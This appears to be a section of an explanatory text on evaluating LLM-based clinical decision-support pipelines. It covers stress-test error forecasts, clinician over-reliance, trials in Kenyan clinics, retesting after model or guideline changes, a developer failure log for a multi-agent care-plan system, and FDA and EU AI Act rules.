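A pharmacist who finds a dangerous prescription in step 3 has to tell the prescriber. Only the pipeline stays silent.

If $n_g$ live notes are of kind $g$ and the stress test found an error rate of $e_g$ for that kind, the forecast is

$$\text{expected errors} = \sum_g n_g e_g.$$

Here are invented results for 1,000 notes. The stress test did not cover notes in which the doctor had copied an old drug list, so the tester assumes they have the same error rate as ordinary notes.

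| Kind of note | Live notes | Forecast error rate | Expected errors | Observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug names | 600 | 4% | 24 | 27 |
| Brand names | 300 | 10% | 30 | 33 |
| Copied drug list | 100 | 4% (assumed) | 4 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 58 | 85 |

The total number of errors is almost 50% higher than forecast. For the two kinds of note that the tester had studied, however, the differences from the forecast are well within chance. Most of the extra errors (21 of 27) come from copied lists, which the next stress test should include. A tester who compared only the totals might have concluded that stress tests do not work.

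Results from one hospital cannot show that stress tests generally predict performance. Researchers would need to stress-test several pipelines, or one pipeline for several hospitals, and check whether the pipelines or hospitals with the largest forecast drops also have the worst results in silent running. The silent test of the system that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy did part of this by comparing its results with an earlier test, but that was an ordinary test, not a stress-test forecast.

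### What clinicians do with the output

Silent running cannot show whether clinicians will trust a pipeline too much. Suppose 1,000 patients need a bleeding alert. The old pipeline misses 100 of them, but doctors still check for interactions themselves and catch 80, which leaves 20 patients at risk. A new, more accurate pipeline misses 60, but doctors have come to rely on it and catch 12 of those, which leaves 48 patients at risk.

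Doctors may also write differently once they know a program reads their notes. Some might switch to generic drug names because the pipeline handles them better, which would reduce errors. Others might stop a patient's ibuprofen and then paste "alert: warfarin with ibuprofen" into the note, and the LLM could list ibuprofen as a current drug.

A correct alert does not help if the doctor ignores it. The preprint *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* describes clinicians who acknowledge alerts only to dismiss them and who write their notes around a system's output. It reinterprets 12 published cases, so it is better evidence that these behaviors occur than of how often they occur.

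*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers an LLM system in live use, which advised clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya from July to September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, or about one for every 22 records. An offline test might have estimated the 7.8%, but the amount of harmful advice that reaches the notes also depends on the clinicians. The LLM did good too, since in 118 records the final notes no longer contained a risk that was in the clinician's first version.

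The system's advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in all but 14 records. Harmful advice appeared in 115 records, so at least 101 of those must have agreed with the guidelines, and a test of guideline agreement alone would have missed them. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, which could mean that they ignored the advice or that the notes needed no changes.

A randomised trial can measure the effect on patients. In March 2025, *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics* counted 23 registered clinical trials of LLMs, none with results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* has since reported on 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, finding no sign of harm and no clear benefit. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had an LLM's help and in 2.0% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favoured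 the LLM, but its 95% interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included 1.

None of these results establishes that a larger performance drop in a stress test means a larger drop in hospital use. Records of live use can still make stress tests more realistic. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) gave 28 physicians at a Brussels hospital an LLM assistant for a month. The physicians held 482 conversations with it, most often to summarise records, find information or draft notes. A tester could use such logs to decide which tasks to test and how much weight to give each.

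### When to test again

A test result applies to the version of the pipeline that was tested. Some changes to the pipeline invalidate nearly all of the earlier evidence, while others leave part of it intact.

| Change | Results to discard | Results that usually remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| New LLM version or edited prompt | Extraction accuracy, flip rates, abstention rates, response times, silent running | Proofs and mutation scores for the rules |
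| New ontology release | Knowledge coverage, matching of phrases to concepts | Extraction accuracy, if the LLM's prompt does not include the ontology |
| Revised guideline | Answer keys for the affected cases, the specification and any proofs based on it | Extraction accuracy, if the new rules need no new facts |
| New site | Silent running, error rates, share of correct alerts, knowledge coverage | Proofs, if the site follows the same guideline |

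After any of these changes, the tester should also rerun the saved stress-test cases through the whole pipeline, because a change to one component can expose a fault in another.

Even a small prompt edit needs a new test. After the system checking a mental-health chatbot was revised, it blocked more replies, mainly because its questions had been reworded. Guideline revisions can also change what the LLM has to extract. If the hospital exempts NSAID gels from the bleeding rule, the LLM has to report whether ibuprofen is a gel or a tablet, which no earlier test scored.

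If an outside company hosts the LLM, the model may change without the hospital's knowledge. The hospital can ask for a fixed version and run the same few dozen notes through it every day to detect changes. When it wants to upgrade, it can run the new version silently alongside the old one on the same live notes.

### A log of 31 failures

The supplement to a 2026 preprint shows how changes cause failures in practice. It contains the developers' log for a system in which six LLM agents prepare a care plan for a pharmacist and fixed programs check the agents' work. All the patients are synthetic. By 29 March 2026, the log had 31 entries, and the developers had closed 21 of them.

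In one entry, the agent that writes the plan left out one of the patient's ten drugs. The omission triggered a revision that passed through four other agents, and the run time rose from 11–13 minutes to 41. A test that scored only the final plan would have missed the delay. The developers now use a program that lists every drug before the agent starts writing.

Several failures followed attempts to improve the system. While reorganising the safety checks, the developers accidentally deleted one for an interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic. Later, the plans became so good that the agent meant to challenge them agreed with one for a high-risk patient. The system then marked the case green, although the patient's laboratory results were badly out of date. A fixed rule now gives such patients at least a yellow. The developers had also written a program to calculate patients' ages but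 had not connected it to the agents, so an LLM still calculated the same patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another. Testing the program alone would not have revealed the problem.

The log also includes an example of evidence that still holds after a change. The developers rebuilt the document collection the agents search. The safety check for warfarin and digoxin, a heart drug, reads the patient's record directly, and its main outputs for the test patients stayed identical.

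However, the developers validated the system on only four test patients, over 81 runs. The supplement also defines the highest severity level, red, in two ways. The first definition requires a drug level or INR above the safe range, symptoms of toxicity and an interacting drug, while the second leaves out the interacting drug. A patient on warfarin with a high INR and bleeding, but no interacting drug, would get a red under the second definition and possibly only a yellow under the first. The one test patient at this level meets both definitions, so the tests can't be used to determine which one the program follows.

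### US and EU rules

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes to an AI-enabled medical device along with the device itself by describing them in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan cover the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps these three parts. A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new submission, while a significant change outside the plan probably does. A manufacturer who expects to replace the LLM in a pipeline would therefore benefit from including the replacement in the plan.

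FDA's guidance is nonbinding, so it does not require anyone to test on shifted data. In the 2024 text, FDA recommends setting acceptance criteria in advance and considering the patient groups and settings in which clinicians will use the device. According to FDA Law Blog's *Small change* (2025), the plan should also explain how the manufacturer will obtain test data for each change. A manufacturer could meet these recommendations with stress tests. Once FDA has authorised the plan, departing from it can lead to legal action, so a pass mark in the plan has more force than the guidance.

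The EU AI Act is binding law. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 will require these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifetime, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. A change in how a hospital writes its notes could plausibly count as one of these, but the article does not require testing on shifted data or set a maximum drop in accuracy.
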